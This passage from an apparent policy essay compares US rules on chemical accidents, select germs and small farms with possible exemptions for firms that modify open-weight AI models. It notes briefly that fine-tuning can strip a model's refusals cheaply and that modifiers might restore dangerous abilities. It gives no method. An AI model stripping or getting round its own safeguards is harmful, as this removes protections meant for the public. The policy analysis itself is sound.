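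### Chemicals on the site

American rules on chemical accidents depend little on company size. The Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program (40 CFR Part 68) applies to any site that has more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance in one process. The list contains 77 toxic substances and 63 flammable ones, and the thresholds are lower for the more dangerous toxic substances.

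| Substance | Threshold quantity |
|---|---|
| Phosgene | 500 pounds |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 1,000 pounds |
| Chlorine | 2,500 pounds |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 10,000 pounds |
| Propane | 10,000 pounds |

A town's water plant with one 2,000-pound cylinder of chlorine in its treatment process falls below the threshold. If the plant had two connected cylinders, it would be above the threshold, and so would a multinational company with the same two cylinders.

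A site's duties then depend on how dangerous it is. All covered sites must analyse a worst-case release and register a plan. A process has the lightest duties if the worst case wouldn't reach any place where the public might be, no accident in the past five years has caused specified harm off the site, and the operator has coordinated its emergency plans with local responders. Processes in certain industries, or under a related workplace safety rule, have the heaviest duties. Small sites often get relief because their size makes them less dangerous, but their revenue doesn't affect their duties.

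When a threshold is based on quantity, much of the avoidance also does what the regulator wanted. A plant that keeps 2,400 pounds of chlorine instead of 5,000 escapes the rules by roughly halving the amount that could leak, although it may need more frequent deliveries, which bring some risk on the road. By contrast, a French firm that stops at 49 employees escapes the rules without making anyone safer.

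Chemical rules can also fail if their list omits something dangerous. In April 2013 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser company in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. The company had registered the site under the Risk Management Program for its ammonia, but ammonium nitrate was not on the program's list. Politics can create gaps too. Part 68 exempts ammonia that a farmer holds for use as fertiliser, although ammonia is no less toxic on a farm. A capability threshold for AI could have similar weaknesses if lawmakers listed only biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a different danger turned out to matter more.

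For AI models, a score on a test of dangerous capability would be a better equivalent of pounds of chlorine than training compute. Twice as much chlorine can poison a larger area, but compute is a poor measure of the danger that fine-tuning adds, because removing a model's refusals takes almost none.

### Dangerous germs in small laboratories

The rules for the most dangerous germs and toxins go further. Under Part 73 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, no individual or organisation may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without registering, unless a specific exemption applies. The Agriculture Department has matching rules for diseases of animals and plants. Every registered laboratory, whether a three-person university group or a large government institute, must appoint a responsible official, write plans for security, safety and emergencies, train its staff and accept inspections.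 Everyone with access to the agents must pass an FBI security assessment.

A scientist can hold up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin or 1 milligram of botulinum toxin without registering, because a toxin doesn't multiply and a small amount can do only limited harm. There is no such allowance for a listed virus or bacterium, because a single tube could start a culture and an infection could spread from one person to many others. The size of the laboratory therefore gives little indication of how much harm an accident or theft could do.

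The rules do offer relief, depending on the activity. A hospital laboratory that finds a listed germ in a patient's sample needn't register if it reports the finding and then promptly destroys the sample or transfers it to a registered laboratory. The security plan must give "graded protection" according to the risk of the agent and its intended use, so the three-person laboratory still needs a plan but can write a simpler one if its work is simpler.

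One provision addresses a problem much like the one AI modifiers pose. Regulators can exclude a weakened strain, such as the anthrax strain in a common livestock vaccine, from the rules if it doesn't pose a severe threat. But if anyone manipulates an excluded strain in a way that restores or increases its ability to cause disease, the rules apply again, regardless of how much work the manipulation took or who originally weakened the strain. By contrast, the European one-third rule for AI models measures the modifier's effort rather than the result.

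It is hard to tell how much the germ rules have improved safety, because disastrous accidents and thefts were rare both before and after the rules took effect. Registration and security requirements take time and money away from research, including research on vaccines. A small laboratory may decide not to study a listed germ at all, which reduces the risk of an accident or theft but may delay a treatment.

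### Small farms and a removable exemption

American food safety law exempts some small farms but also provides a way to end an exemption. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) produce safety rule, in Part 112 of Title 21, covers the growing and handling of fruit and vegetables that people often eat raw. It does not cover farms that sell an average of $25,000 of produce a year or less. A farm above that level can still be exempt from most of the rule if its total food sales average less than $500,000 a year over three years and more than half of those sales go directly to consumers, or to restaurants and shops in the same state or within 275 miles. Both dollar limits rise with inflation from a 2011 base.

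The second condition is unusual because it concerns the customers. A family that falls ill after eating lettuce from a farm stand may know where the lettuce came from. If the same lettuce had been bagged with produce from 20 other farms and shipped across the country, investigators could take weeks to trace it. An exempt farm must still display its name and full business address where people buy its produce, and keep records showing that it qualifies.

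The FDA can withdraw the exemption from an individual farm if an active outbreak investigation links the illness directly to the farm, or if conditions there make withdrawal necessary to prevent an outbreak. The agency must first tell the farm of the problem and give it a chance to respond. After a final order, the farm normally has 120 days to comply with the full rule, and the FDA can later restore the exemption.

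The case is mixed because how much a farm sells limits only part of the harm it can cause. A farm that sells a tenth as much lettuce will usually expose about a tenth as many people, but each serving could be just as contaminated. Bacteria can also multiply and sometimes spread between people, so an outbreak can grow beyond the farm's customers. Still, one small farm can grow only so much lettuce, and the agency can stop further sales once it finds the source.

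### Which comparison fits open models

The table compares the cases by how they treat a small holder and whether that holder's size limits the harm.

| Law | What brings the main duty | Does small size limit the harm? | Relief for a small holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| French labour rules | 50 employees | Yes, mostly | No works council or profit-sharing duty |
| US audit check | $75 million in publicly held shares, with exceptions | Yes, for investors | Managers assess controls without an auditor's check |
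| US bank rules after 2018 | $250 billion in assets, with some rules from $100 billion | Not reliably | Looser rules on cash reserves and stress tests |
| US chemical accident rules | Quantity of a listed substance | Only if the quantity is small | Lighter duties if a release can't reach the public |
| US germ rules | Any amount of a listed germ | No | None for size, but plans follow the risk |
| US produce safety rule | Food sales and type of customer | Partly | Name, address and records, with a removable exemption |

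Pathogens are the closest comparison to powerful open-weight models. Regulators can learn almost nothing about the danger of a pathogen from the laboratory's budget, or about the danger of a model from the modifier's revenue. Both can also multiply once they leave the holder's control.

But listed germs and open models differ in how people obtain them. A laboratory usually gets a listed germ from another registered laboratory and needs approval for the transfer. Regulators can therefore keep track of the registered organisations, which number fewer than 300, and locking up one laboratory's anthrax makes anthrax harder to get. Anyone can download K3.1 Pro without asking, copies are perfect and cost almost nothing, and modifiers number in the thousands, so locking up one firm's unchanged copy would not make the model harder to get.

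Open weights are like a published genome in that authorities cannot recall them once thousands of people have saved copies. For this reason, US pathogen rules cover genetic material that can produce a listed virus, but not the published sequence that describes it. For AI, the nearest equivalent to that material is the rented computing power that large models need, although running a model is much easier than building a virus.

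A rule on possession therefore makes little sense for models that are already public. The comparison with germs is stronger when a firm creates something that wasn't public before, such as a model with a hacking skill that the original developer had left out. At least until the firm publishes the weights, it is the only holder, and keeping them private can still prevent harm. The comparison is weaker if the firm has only removed refusals, because many others can do the same.

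The small farm may be a better comparison for a firm that runs a harmless product on its own servers. Like the farm, the firm knows its customers and can stop selling if something goes wrong, unless it has published its modified weights. Lawmakers could reasonably treat a hosted model and a published one differently, even if the firm, its revenue and its model were the same.

### What could carry over

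Lawmakers could make an AI exemption removable, like the FDA's exemption for farms. A modifier would lose the exemption if investigators linked its service to a serious attack, or if a test showed that its safeguards had failed. The test matters more for AI than for produce, because nobody can recall published weights after an attack. The 120 days that farms get to comply would also be too long for a service already helping attackers.

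An exemption that can be withdrawn works only if the regulator can find the firm. The farm's sign with its name and address makes that possible at little cost. A modifier's short notice about its original model could also do this if it named the modifier, and it would let investigators trace a model the way they trace food.

The audit rules and the germ rules both reduce paperwork while keeping a central duty. For AI, that duty could be to run the short refusal test and repair any damage, with simpler records for small firms. Companies with the audit exemption still assess their own controls but correct their accounts more often than other companies, which is a reason not to remove outside checks altogether. A regulator could avoid most of the expense of a yearly audit by repeating the refusal test on a random sample of small firms. If it picked one firm in 20 each year, the average firm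 would be checked once in 20 years, but any firm could be picked in any year.

An AI law could follow the rule on weakened germs and apply the full duties to an exempt modifier whose changes restored a dangerous ability that the original developer had removed, even if the training cost $100. This would work only if someone had tested the original model.

Public agencies already help small firms meet safety duties that they can't easily afford. The Environmental Protection Agency offers free software that estimates how far a chemical release could spread, so a small water plant needn't pay someone else to work it out. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American workplaces, funds free and confidential safety visits for small businesses. The consultants who make these visits are separate from the inspectors and don't issue fines. The employer must agree to correct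 any serious hazard they find, and they can refer the case to the inspectors if the employer fails to do so.

Free public testing of AI models could follow the same pattern, giving firms a fixed time to repair weak safeguards before any penalty applied, so that they had less reason to avoid a test. It would also relieve firms of the fixed cost that justified the exemption in Bradford's model, but it would reduce the total cost only if the testers spread their tools and expertise over many firms. Otherwise, if the public paid most of the $50,000 in the earlier example, testing the ten-person firm could still cost the public more than the harm it prevented.
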